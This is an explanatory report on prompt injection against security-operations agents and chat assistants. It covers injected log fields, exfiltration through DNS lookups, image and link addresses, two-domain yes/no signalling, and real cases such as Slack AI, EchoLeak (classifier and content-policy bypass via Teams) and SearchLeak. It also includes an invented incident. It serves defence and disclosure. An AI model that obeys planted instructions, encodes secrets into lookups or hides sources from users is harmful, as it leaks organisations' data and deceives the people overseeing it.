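# How manipulated security agents can leak incident data and secrets

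## What a security agent knows and how an attacker can steer it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and responds to attacks on them. Many SOCs now give part of this work to security agents, which are language models that investigate or respond to alerts by calling tools. A security agent reads logs, follows up suspicious activity and writes a summary for the human analysts. To do this, it needs access to confidential material, such as the state of an investigation and the passwords and keys that turn up in logs. It also reads a lot of text that attackers wrote, because the log of an attack records what the attacker sent.

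That combination lets an attacker steal data without needing to log in to anything. The attacker can plant an instruction in something the agent will read. If the agent follows it, the agent can send incident notes or secrets outside the organisation in a ticket, a chat message, an email or a query to an outside service.

### From log entry to closed ticket

A web server writes a line of text for every request it receives. *Log Files*, part of the documentation for the Apache web server, lists the fields in a typical line: the client's network address, the user name if there was one, the time, the page requested, a status code, the size of the reply, the page the visitor reports coming from, and the browser's description of itself. A status code beginning with 4 means that the client made an error.

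Suppose a company's public web server starts to record hundreds of such errors, all from one address. The company's SIEM (security information and event management platform) collects logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules over them. One rule counts error responses per address and raises an alert when the count passes a threshold. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts. A rule of this kind, for repeated errors from the same source, raised 33 of them, all caused by a real attack. Other rules raised far more false alarms. The one for successful logins to a mail server raised 433 of the alerts, all harmless.

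Sorting the 33 from the 433 starts with triage, in which an analyst either closes an alert or passes it on for deeper investigation. A closed alert may get no further look. In the web server's case, the analyst searches the SIEM for the offending address, finds that one of its later requests uploaded a program, and escalates the alert. Part of the response may then run automatically. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs scripted response steps, called playbooks, through connections to other tools. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance that Australia's government issued with partner agencies abroad, gives quarantining a machine, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples. Here the playbook cuts the server off from the network. Engineers rebuild it, an analyst writes up what happened, and the ticket closes.

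By then the team has built up a case file: everything gathered on one incident, including alerts, log extracts, notes and conclusions.

### The agent's loop

A security agent takes over some or all of the work between the alert and the verdict. Its model only produces text. The software around the model gives it a list of tools, runs any tool request it writes, and adds the result to the text it reads next. The model starts with the alert and keeps choosing tools and reading results until it writes a verdict.

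The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. They could fetch alerts by rule, machine and time, search for everything involving a given address or user name, count alerts, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up which machine an identifier belonged to. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a more tightly scripted loop for investigating a suspicious web server. In the first call, the model chooses up to four ready-made database queries and adds a keyword search of its own. In the second, it summarises the results. In the last, it rules the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for more evidence, in which case the loop runs again (at most twice in all).

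Two features of this loop matter for leaks. The first is that the model's input grows during the investigation, so it can eventually contain much of the case file alongside raw log lines. The second is that the model chooses its next tool call based on that same text. Even when no attacker is trying to influence the agent, what its tools return can have a large effect on what it does. When one common type of agent in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues found no records in any of its searches, it dismissed 98.6% of real attacks. When at least one search returned something, it dismissed 30.3%. The underlying model was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and a redesigned agent missed far fewer attacks on the same alerts, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best agents can perform.

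The tools in these two experiments can only read data, but commercial agents often have tools that can also write it. These agents reach services such as ticketing and chat through connectors, which are configured links that each have their own credentials.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attacker may type the instruction to the model directly. In the indirect form, the one that threatens security agents, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it will later process. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to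 make the recruiter's software approve it.

Database programmers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens (pieces of text) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of the sequence as data and train the model to give that part less weight, but both methods can only make an attack less likely to work. The size of that effect has to be measured. In one set of tests on log entries, attacks worked between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the wording and the task.

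A manipulated agent can do more harm than giving a wrong answer because it has permissions. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there. In Hardy's account, the code was correct until someone gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. After that, it acted with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart.

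Hardy's remedy was to have the user supply a token with each request. The token would both identify a file and grant the right to write to it, and nobody could produce one for the billing file without already having access. David C doubts that anything so clean will work inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", and he advises using ordinary software to limit what the system can do instead. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. This is strict but workable for an email assistant, but a security agent reads text from anonymous strangers all day and could not investigate anything with only their privileges.

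### Why logs are a special case

To attack most AI assistants, an outsider has to get a document or message in front of them and then wait for a user to ask about it. With an agent that reads logs, the outsider can skip that step. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the request carrying an attack can also carry the planted instruction, and that the defender's own systems will store both. The sender of a web request chooses the address it asks for and the browser name it gives, which Apache records exactly as reported, even if it is false. Whoever tries to log in chooses the user name, and security teams want failed attempts on record. Someone looking up a domain name chooses the name. Deleting all these fields before the model sees them would stop the injected text, but they often hold the evidence of the attack.

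A more promising idea is to treat log fields differently according to who wrote them. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) divide cloud logs into values that the cloud provider derives itself, such as the network address a request came from, and values that the client supplies, such as file names. They would shorten the client's text, neutralise its special characters and mark it as data before any model reads it, and use only the provider's values to link events together. Their prototype does the linking but not the rest, which they say rules out using it in production. They warn that planted text can induce the agent to make tool calls outside the investigation, which is how a leak through a tool begins.

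An attacker can plant text in an application's error messages as well as in request fields. *LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that debug cloud software, reports that the attacker only needs to influence the error messages the application writes to its log, which takes no cloud permissions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests left misleading monitoring data and steered agents into compromising the computer clusters they were running. It also reports a defence that stopped those attacks by cleaning the data according to its structure, without hurting the agents' normal performance, so planted text will not always work.

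An outsider writing into a log also knows little about the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which contestants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. The paper notes that real attackers rarely have this much information and would first need to discover tool names or target addresses. Someone probing a web server may not know that an agent will ever read the log, let alone which tools it has. But each attempt takes only one web request, and an attacker can send thousands with different wording.

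### What there is to steal

Three kinds of data are at stake: investigation findings, credentials in logs, and detection logic.

Investigation findings record what the defenders know, suspect and plan to do, and intruders already look for this information. MITRE's *Log Enumeration* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that intruders search SIEMs and individual machines' logs, and that some watch logs in real time to follow the response and adjust to it. Gaps in the findings also help them, since an intruder who controls five machines and sees only three in a case file learns which two are still safe to use.

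Credentials get into logs mostly by accident, often when a program fails and writes out whatever it was handling. Apache copies anything a script sends to its error output into the server's error log, so a script that prints its settings when it crashes can leave a password there. Security products can also leak data this way. In May 2026 Splunk (2026), which makes one of the best-known SIEMs, disclosed such a flaw (CVE-2026-20239). When a network connection failed, one component discarded the data it was about to pass on and wrote all of it to a log as a warning. That data could include session cookies, which websites use to recognise users who have already logged in, and the text of replies containing other sensitive data. The log entries went to the _internal index, where Splunk records its own operation, and any user whose role gave access to that index could read them. Splunk rated the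 flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, fixed it in versions 10.2.2 and 10.0.5, and advised customers to limit the index to administrators. A security agent with access to the index could have read the same cookies, and an agent asked to find out why connections were failing would have had a good reason to search there.

Detection logic means the rules, thresholds and exclusions that decide what raises an alert. Much of it is not secret, since the Australian guidance encourages organisations to use common rules from vendors and the security community. The local adjustments are more sensitive. Teams have to keep tuning their rules to catch attacks without overwhelming analysts with alerts, and an attacker who learns the resulting thresholds can stay just under them. This kind of leak may also last the longest, because a company can revoke a stolen key the day it discovers the theft, while a leaked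 threshold remains useful until somebody happens to change it.

### Three conditions for a leak

In June 2025 Willison described three conditions that together leave an agent open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. He called them the "lethal trifecta". An agent that meets all three will not always leak data, because the model still has to follow the planted instruction. But Willison does not think products that promise to catch 95% of attacks make an agent safe, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In his view, the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

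Outbound channels may be the only part of a security agent's access that can realistically be restricted, because the agent needs private data to investigate and the logs it reads contain untrusted text. An outbound channel is any tool call or displayed output that can carry data to someone outside the investigation. Examples include tickets, chat messages, emails and webhooks, which are web addresses that accept data sent automatically by other programs. An enrichment lookup, a query to an outside service about a suspicious address, domain, file or link, is also an outbound channel because the query itself leaves the organisation. Even a link that the agent writes into a chat can carry data in its text, and many chat services will fetch the link automatically to show a preview. An egress restriction is a limit, enforced outside the model, on where an agent's data can go. It is often an allowlist,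 which permits listed destinations and refuses all others.

### An invented incident

While the agent is still investigating, and before anyone has cut off the company's web server (host A), the intruder has already used that server to break into a second company machine (host B). The defenders have not noticed the second break-in. Every request the intruder sends to host A adds a line to a log that the agent is reading.

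The case file now contains one item of each kind. Its list of compromised machines contains only host A. The file also contains a cloud key pair, which consists of an identifier and a secret that together give access to the company's cloud account. The agent found the pair while searching for mentions of host A, in a log from a deployment tool that the intruder cannot reach. Finally, the file records the threshold of the rule that raised the first alert, which is more than twenty errors caused by one address in five minutes.

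With the list, the intruder would know to abandon host A and work quietly from host B. The intruder could use the key pair to get into the cloud account, and the threshold to work out how fast to probe the next server without triggering the rule. All of this information is short. The key pair is about sixty characters long, the threshold is two numbers, and the intruder's question about host B has a yes or no answer.

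## Before AI agents: stolen case files and leaking lookups, 2020–2024

Intruders targeted investigation notes and credentials well before security teams gave any work to language models. In the same years, automated security tools accidentally published confidential links through the kind of outside lookup that agents now make.

### Reading the defenders' messages

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that steals companies' data and extorts money from them, sometimes with ransomware. In November 2023 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on the group's methods, *Scattered Spider* (2023). According to Insurance Journal's *FBI Warns on Scattered Spider Hackers, Urges Victims to Come Forward* (2023), the agencies found that the group keeps checking a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for signs that the break-in has been noticed.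 Its members also "frequently join incident remediation and response calls". The agencies thought they probably did this to learn how the security team was hunting them and to prepare new ways in. In July 2025 CISA (2025) and its partners, including Canadian and Australian agencies, updated the advisory with findings from FBI investigations through June of that year.

State intruders want the same information. On January 12, 2024, Microsoft's security team discovered that Midnight Blizzard, a group sponsored by the Russian state, was inside the company's email. Microsoft (2024) explained a week later that the group had got in from late November by password spraying, or trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. This gave it access to an old test account, whose permissions let it read the email of a small percentage of staff, including senior leaders and members of the cybersecurity and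 legal teams. Microsoft's investigation indicated that the intruders first looked for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft did not disclose what they learned or whether they changed their behaviour as a result, so the case is better evidence that intruders want such information than that obtaining it leads to harm.

The harm from the credentials in those mailboxes is clearer. In January Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached its source code, but by March it did. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reproduced a new post in which the company reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into other systems, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use different types of secrets it had found. The theft also affected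 Microsoft's customers. CISA's *Mitigating the Significant Risk From Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft Corporate Email System* (2024), an emergency directive to US government agencies, confirmed that the group had taken correspondence between those agencies and Microsoft.

### Session tokens in a support case

Okta manages logins for other companies. When a customer has trouble with it, Okta's support staff may need a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. A HAR file can contain session tokens, and anyone who holds a valid token can act as the user who logged in. The file stays attached to the support case, much as a log extract containing a password stays in a SOC's case file.

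From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to files belonging to 134 customers in Okta's support system, fewer than 1% of Okta's customers. Okta's chief security officer described the breach in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). The intruder used tokens from HAR files to hijack the Okta sessions of five customers. The Record named three of them: the password manager 1Password, the access management firm BeyondTrust and the internet security company Cloudflare. Bradbury did not report how many of the files held working tokens, so five out of 134 can't be read as the intruder's success rate.

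The intruder had used a service account (an account meant for software) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Okta thinks the password most likely leaked from the employee's Google account or one of their personal devices.

1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, the day after the intruder first got in, but Okta did not disable the service account until October 17, partly because of how its system logged file access. Opening a file from within a support case records one type of event, and opening it from the separate Files tab records another. The intruder used the Files tab, but Okta's investigators searched only for the first type. They missed the downloads for 14 days, until BeyondTrust gave them a network address that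 the intruder had used. Okta then revoked the tokens in the stolen files. It also released a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes, which makes a stolen token harder to use. Okta had still underestimated the theft, and in late November it admitted that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users, as Krebs on Security (2023) reported.

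### What attackers gain from knowing a rule

The best evidence on detection logic comes from an experiment rather than a theft. In *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues tried to evade rules from Sigma, a large public collection that many organisations load into their SIEMs. They used all 292 rules in the February 2021 collection for detecting malicious program launches on Windows, the most common type of rule in Sigma at the time. Most of the conditions in these rules match particular text in the command that starts the program or in the program's file path.

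For each rule, the researchers ran the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine and checked that the rule detected it. They then looked for another way to write the command that did the same thing without setting off that rule, or any other Sigma rule that the original had not set off. They evaded 110 rules completely and 19 in part, together 44% of the rules. They suspected that another 51 could be evaded but could not confirm it, usually because they lacked the software the rule covered or because the analysis would have taken too long. Twelve rules were broken and did not detect what their writers had intended.

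The techniques were simple. The researchers added characters the program ignores, replaced an option with its synonym, left out unnecessary characters, reordered the options or wrote a value in a different notation. They do not think writing better rules can solve the problem, because no rule can list every variation of a command.

Attackers can practice evading Sigma rules because the rules are public. They can't do this with a company's private rules unless those rules leak. But Uetz and colleagues did not compare attackers who knew the rules with attackers who did not, and they point out that some attackers evade rules by accident. The 44% therefore measures how fragile a known rule is, which is not quite the same as what an attacker gains by learning it. The gain is clearer with a threshold rule like the one in the invented incident, because an attacker who knows the threshold only has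 to slow down to stay below it.

A team can also still detect some attacks designed to evade a leaked rule. The researchers built AMIDES, a detector that uses machine learning to flag commands that resemble what a rule describes, even if they do not match it. They tested it on four weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users and on 512 evasions they had written. It caught 70% of the evasions without raising a false alarm.

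### How security tools published private links

A link can be a credential too. Many websites put a long random string in a page's address and show the page to anyone who has that address. A customer can then open an invoice, or an employee can reset a password, without logging in. This is safe as long as nobody else sees the link.

urlscan.io is a service that visits suspicious links for its users and reports what it finds. A scan can record a great deal, as IT World Canada's *URL scanning service leaked links to sensitive web pages* lists: the full link, any address it redirects to, the network requests the page makes, a screenshot and the page's complete HTML. The company describes three levels of visibility in *Scan Visibility Best Practices* (2022). Anyone can find a Public scan, including through a search engine. Only paying customers whom the company has vetted can find an Unlisted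 scan, and only the submitter and the submitter's team can find a Private one. The company encourages customers to choose Public or Unlisted where they can, because a scan that others can see helps them recognise the same attack.

*How to Categorize and Prevent Risks of Sensitive Links in URLScan* (Rijal, Nipper and Emek, 2022) recounts that from January to September 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub sent urlscan.io a link every time a customer built a website with GitHub Pages. GitHub wanted to catch phishing sites, but it mistakenly submitted the scans as Public and so disclosed the names of private repositories. It warned customers by email in February 2022. That email prompted the security company Positive Security to look for other confidential material on urlscan.io, as PortSwigger's *Urlscan.io API unwittingly leaks sensitive URLs, data* reported in November 2022. The researchers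 found links for resetting passwords, creating accounts, signing documents, joining meetings and viewing invoices, all of which anyone could search for without an account.

Most of the people whose links appeared on urlscan.io had probably never heard of it. The service listed integrations with 26 commercial security products, from vendors including Palo Alto and Splunk, and 22 open-source projects. In a SOAR platform with such an integration, a playbook could extract every link from an incoming email and submit them all for scanning. A mistake in the playbook, a wrong setting in the integration or the account, or a bug in the integration could make those scans Public. PortSwigger reported that many integrations ignored the visibility setting on the customer's account, so a company could choose the safe setting and still publish its employees' links.

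Positive Security tested whether security tools were the source of the leaks by emailing a unique link to each address it had found leaked through urlscan.io. If the link then appeared on urlscan.io, something or someone handling the recipient's email had submitted it. The test could not identify the tool responsible or rule out that a cautious employee had pasted in the link by hand. The researchers also wrote to many of the people affected, and one organisation replied. It had emailed an employee a link for signing a work contract, and its own investigation found that a misconfigured SOAR playbook had leaked the link. This is only one confirmed cause, but it is consistent with the results of the email test.

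An attacker could use the same test to find an email address whose incoming links became public, then ask a website to reset the password for that address. The website would email a reset link, the victim's security tool would submit it for scanning, and the attacker could copy it from the public results and choose a new password before the link expired. Fabian Bräunlein, Positive Security's co-founder, told PortSwigger that this would work on banking and social media accounts as well as company services. Sometimes the attacker could get in even if the victim had no account, because many workplace services admit anyone with an email address at the right company. The attacker could register as a new employee with the victim's address and read internal chats or code.

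Rijal and colleagues, who worked on security at Tinder, found that employers were exposing new employees in much the same way. Many companies email new employees an invitation to set up single sign-on, which gives them one login for all their work applications. The researchers' first search for one such service returned 1,300 invitation links, and 20 to 50 new ones that still worked appeared every day. A stranger with a working link could choose the employee's password and set up the second login step. The researchers also found a way to identify invitations to companies' ticketing systems. Tickets can include security issues, so a leaked link could also lead to investigation findings.

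Positive Security reported its results to urlscan.io in July 2022. Later that month, urlscan.io released a new version that made the visibility setting more prominent and let the owner of a team account set a maximum visibility for everyone on the team. It also added rules that delete scans matching known sensitive patterns, contacted customers who were submitting large numbers of Public scans, and began checking whether SOAR integrations followed their users' choices. Some fixes had to be made in other companies' products. ashukla, a staff member at the security company Fortinet, posted a notice urging customers to install a new version of Fortinet's urlscan.io connector, which made scans Private by default.

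Johannes Gilger, urlscan.io's chief executive, told PortSwigger that a service like his would always carry some risk of unintended disclosure. Later measurements support this. For *The Silent Spill* (2026), Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues collected 6.1 million public links from scanning services, web archives and paste sites between January and April 2025. Their software flagged 12,331 as likely leaks, including 26 working password-reset links and 83 keys for accessing software services. urlscan.io supplied 90% of all the links but only 63.5% of those flagged, although the researchers had searched each source differently. When they rechecked 2,000 of the flagged links after 75 days, 38% still opened without a login.

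Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues, in *LEAKYLINKS*, reviewed 20 scanning services and found that six published full links from ordinary security work. In three weeks of October 2025, these six published 2.3 million different links, at least 4,417 of which opened pages with private information, including visa applications and government documents. To test whether anyone was watching, the researchers submitted links to decoy pages with addresses that nobody could have guessed. The pages received 2,710 visits, not counting the first visit to each, which the researchers assumed was the scanner's. More than a third came from network addresses that other defenders had already reported as suspicious. Mustafa told Theobald (2026), in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor*, that the team could not prove malicious intent. However, some visitors requested files that the pages never mentioned, such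 as a cloud configuration file, which is hard to explain as ordinary indexing.

### What a lookup gives away, and to whom

In *Public URL scanning tools*, Ducklin demonstrated the basic problem with a simple test that needed no real page or secret. He added some words of his own to the end of a link and submitted it to urlscan.io. He then searched the site from a different browser and network address and found the link with his words in it.

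The operator of an enrichment service always receives the text of a lookup. The service's other users may also receive it, depending on what the service publishes or sells, and so may the domain's owner, if the lookup contacts the owner's computers. How much each party learns depends on the type of lookup.

A hash lookup reveals the least. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a service that has never seen the file normally can't reconstruct it from the hash. The service's operator learns little more than that somebody is interested in a particular file. In 2021 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes advice for defenders, recommended searching for the hash on VirusTotal, a popular malware-scanning service, before considering an upload. VirusTotal (2026) has since made hash-only lookups the default for agents' instruction files in one of its own plugins.

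ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* warns that uploading a file to VirusTotal discloses everything in it, because the service shares uploads with about 70 security vendors and makes them available to its premium customers. The article reports that a search of VirusTotal for files called "invoice.pdf" returned more than 17,000 results, most of which nobody had marked as malicious. In July 2023, The Hacker News' *VirusTotal Data Leak Exposes Some Registered Customers' Details* reported that an employee had accidentally uploaded a file with the names of 5,600 VirusTotal customers.

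An upload can also warn the attacker. In *OPSEC for Blue Teams*, Bakker advises against uploading malware from a targeted attack because the attacker knows the file's hash and can search for it every day. If the file was made for a single victim, the first result means that the victim has found it. The upload therefore reveals one of the most valuable findings in the case file without exposing any of its text.

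Scanning a link gives the scanning service the whole address, including any secret string in it, and often a copy of the page. The service has to visit the page to scan it, so the website's owner sees the visit. Phishers often give each recipient a different link, in which case they can also tell from the visit which recipient's company is investigating.

When an analyst checks a domain against a reputation service's existing records, the query can stay with that service. A live lookup through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, may reach a name server that the domain's owner controls. This happens if no server along the way has a stored answer, and the owner's server then receives the full name. The owner can invent any number of names under the domain, and a name that nobody has looked up before will usually reach that server. A lookup of "report.example.com",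 for instance, would send the word "report" to the server responsible for example.com.

### When the attacker chooses the query

In 2022 the attacker could choose when a leak happened by requesting a password reset, but had little control over what leaked. The playbook submitted links from emails unchanged. The attacker could not have used it to extract details of an investigation, because it never read the case file and had no way to put the file's contents into a link.

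A security agent writes its own queries, so if it follows a planted instruction, it can copy something from the case file into a page address or domain name and look it up. DNS allows up to 63 characters between two dots and about 250 in the whole name. The cloud key pair from the invented incident is about 60 characters long and would fit into a single lookup, even after the agent had converted it into characters that DNS accepts. The agent could also search for something it had not yet found and send that. The request would look fairly normal, because an investigator's job includes checking unfamiliar domains that turn up in logs.

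The attacker can also choose who receives the query, which undermines much of the 2022 repair. Making scans Private hides the results from the service's other users, but the scanner still visits the page. If the page is on the attacker's website, that visit sends the attacker's server the full address, including the stolen data. Deletion rules and filters for sensitive patterns do not help much either, because they target things like password-reset links, and an agent can encode the data so that it matches none of the patterns. A hash lookup is much harder to exploit, provided the tool accepts only a correctly formed hash and sends it to one fixed service. An agent could still disguise a few dozen characters as a hash, but the attacker would need a way to see the service's incoming queries.

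Some leaks need no hidden text. The intruder in the invented incident wants to know whether the defenders have found host B. The planted instruction could name two domains that the intruder owns and tell the agent to look up the first if host B is in the case file and the second if it is not. Both names could be ordinary. The intruder would learn the answer by seeing which domain's name server received a query, and a filter that searched the query for secrets would find none.

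## Assistants that leaked through links and images, 2023–2026

An assistant can send data out without calling any tool if its answer appears in a web page, because the reader's browser can send it.

Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to create headings, links and images. The chat page turns the Markdown into web content, where an image is an address that the browser must request to show the picture. An attacker can plant an instruction for the model to include an image whose address leads to the attacker's server and ends with private text. The browser requests that address as soon as the answer appears, and the server logs the text. The reader may see a broken image, or nothing if the picture is a single pixel.

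A link's address can carry text in the same way, but the browser requests the link only when the reader clicks. The attacker has to persuade the reader to click, unless the answer appears in a chat service that fetches posted links for previews.

In a SOC, the reader would be the analyst who opens the agent's summary. The request would leave from the analyst's computer, so restricting the agent server's connections would not stop it.

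### A key pair in one web address

Base64, a common encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols, produces four characters for every three, so the 60-character key pair from the invented incident becomes 80 characters. The attacker's domain name and the rest of the web address might add another 40, for a total of about 120. Browsers and web servers commonly accept addresses of 2,000 characters or more.

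Some security teams look for theft by measuring how much data leaves each computer. This request might total 1,000 bytes, including the standard information that a browser adds. The attacker needs only one such request, but an alarm set at 10 megabytes an hour would not go off until a computer had sent about 10,000 of them within the hour. Opening a news site can produce dozens of requests of a similar size.

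Length matters more if the attacker wants the whole case file. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* notes that web addresses can seem inconvenient for moving a lot of data. A file of 30,000 characters would grow to 40,000 in Base64 and fill twenty addresses of 2,000 characters each. Twenty broken images in a summary might make an analyst suspicious, although the total would still be far below 10 megabytes.

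An intruder can learn the answer about host B from a choice between two links, just as from a choice between two domain names. Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes an August 2024 demonstration by the researcher Michael Bargury, who hid an instruction in an email that a user asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise. The instruction told Copilot to check the company's files to see whether quarterly earnings had passed $53 billion, then offer the reader one of two links depending on the answer. Both links led to real pages on the same website, whose owner would learn what Copilot had found if the reader clicked either one.

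### The first leaks and their fixes

Roman Samoilenko demonstrated the image leak in ChatGPT in April 2023. His method used a web page that added an instruction to any text a visitor copied from it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the model put parts of the chat into the address of a one-pixel image (Willison, 2023). Johann Rehberger independently found the same flaw that spring. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also worked when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a malicious web page.

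Microsoft closed the leak in Bing Chat on June 15, 2023, ten weeks after receiving a report, according to *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red. Anthropic took two weeks that July. Claude stopped loading images until the user clicked "Show Image", so an attacker now needed the user to click, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

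OpenAI received its first report in early April but took no visible action until December. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* recounts that Rehberger could still capture a consenting volunteer's chat the day before the fix appeared. After the fix, ChatGPT's web page checked with OpenAI whether an image address was safe before loading it. Willison (2023) thought it a bit odd that the company had not simply blocked images from other sites.

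*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) reports that the phone apps still lacked this check, as did the Mac app that OpenAI released in 2024. That year OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory that lasted between conversations. Rehberger found that a malicious web page or document could write an instruction into this memory, making ChatGPT leak the user's later conversations too.

Google's chatbot Bard had a stronger defence, called a content security policy, which is a list a website sends to the browser of the places from which a page may load images and other material. The browser enforces the list, so nothing the model writes can change it. But Bard's policy permitted Google's own domains, and outsiders can run programs on one of them through Google's Apps Script service. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Bard reads a Google Doc containing a planted instruction. The resulting image request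 carries the chat to an Apps Script program, which saves it in another Google Doc for the attacker. Rehberger and his colleagues reported this to Google in September 2023.

By the end of 2024 Rehberger had reported the image leak in at least eleven products. In February 2024 he also found a leak through links in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the leak in July.

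### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answered questions by searching messages in the user's private channels and in every public channel in the workspace, including ones the user had never joined. The security company PromptArmor found that a message in one of those public channels could expose the contents of a private one.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a demonstration in which a developer had saved an API key, a secret that lets software use a service, in a private channel. The attacker could not read that channel but created a public one with no other members. There, the attacker posted a message instructing the model to answer anyone who asked for the key with an error message and a link for logging in again, with the key in the link's address.

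When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, it found both messages and produced the link. A single click would send the key to the attacker's server. The answer cited only the developer's private channel, so the developer had no obvious way to tell that someone else's message had shaped it.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on August 14. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that any member of a workspace could search its public channels, which was "intended behavior". The planted message was in a public channel, but the stolen key was in a private one. PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said the flaw could let someone with an existing account in the workspace phish for certain data, and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

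Attackers needed an account, which would have stopped most outsiders, but Slack AI had just begun reading uploaded files too. An employee who uploaded a document from the internet might therefore have brought in the planted text. PromptArmor thought this was very likely to work but had not tested it.

### EchoLeak, 2025

In EchoLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker only had to send the victim an email. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack bypassed a series of defences.

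Microsoft tried to keep planted instructions away from the model with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them. The researchers evaded it by writing the email as if the instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Copilot also removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but its filter missed a less common Markdown notation, so a link written that way still worked if the victim clicked it.

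An image loads without a click, but Copilot's content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from the attacker's server. The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would pass the request on. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a service in Microsoft Teams that would fetch any web address in a request. The image link in Copilot's answer pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address and the stolen text. Teams fetched that address, which sent the text to the attacker's server.

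The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the victim's mailbox, files and Teams conversations. In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive item, and so did not need to know in advance what the context contained. The attacker also asked the recipient not to refer to the email, and Copilot then left it out of the sources for its answer.

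EchoLeak required the victim to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, although Ravia calls it a "zero-click" attack. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as taking leave, and repeated the instruction in each one. This step would be unnecessary against an agent that reads logs.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected them beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in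 commercial use. But Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used it, so the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests.

### SearchLeak, 2026

In July 2025 Microsoft said it designed its products assuming that some planted instructions would succeed. It used ordinary software to block known ways of getting data out, including Markdown images, and looked for variants of reported flaws when it fixed them. Less than a year later, the security company Varonis disclosed a new way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image.

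Copilot's search page accepted a question as part of its web address and passed it to the model as an instruction. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the attacker sends the victim a link to Microsoft's own website that contains an instruction, which Copilot carries out when the victim clicks. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. Subject lines sometimes contain one-time login codes. The attack could also reach calendar entries and any SharePoint or OneDrive files that Copilot had indexed and the victim was allowed to open.

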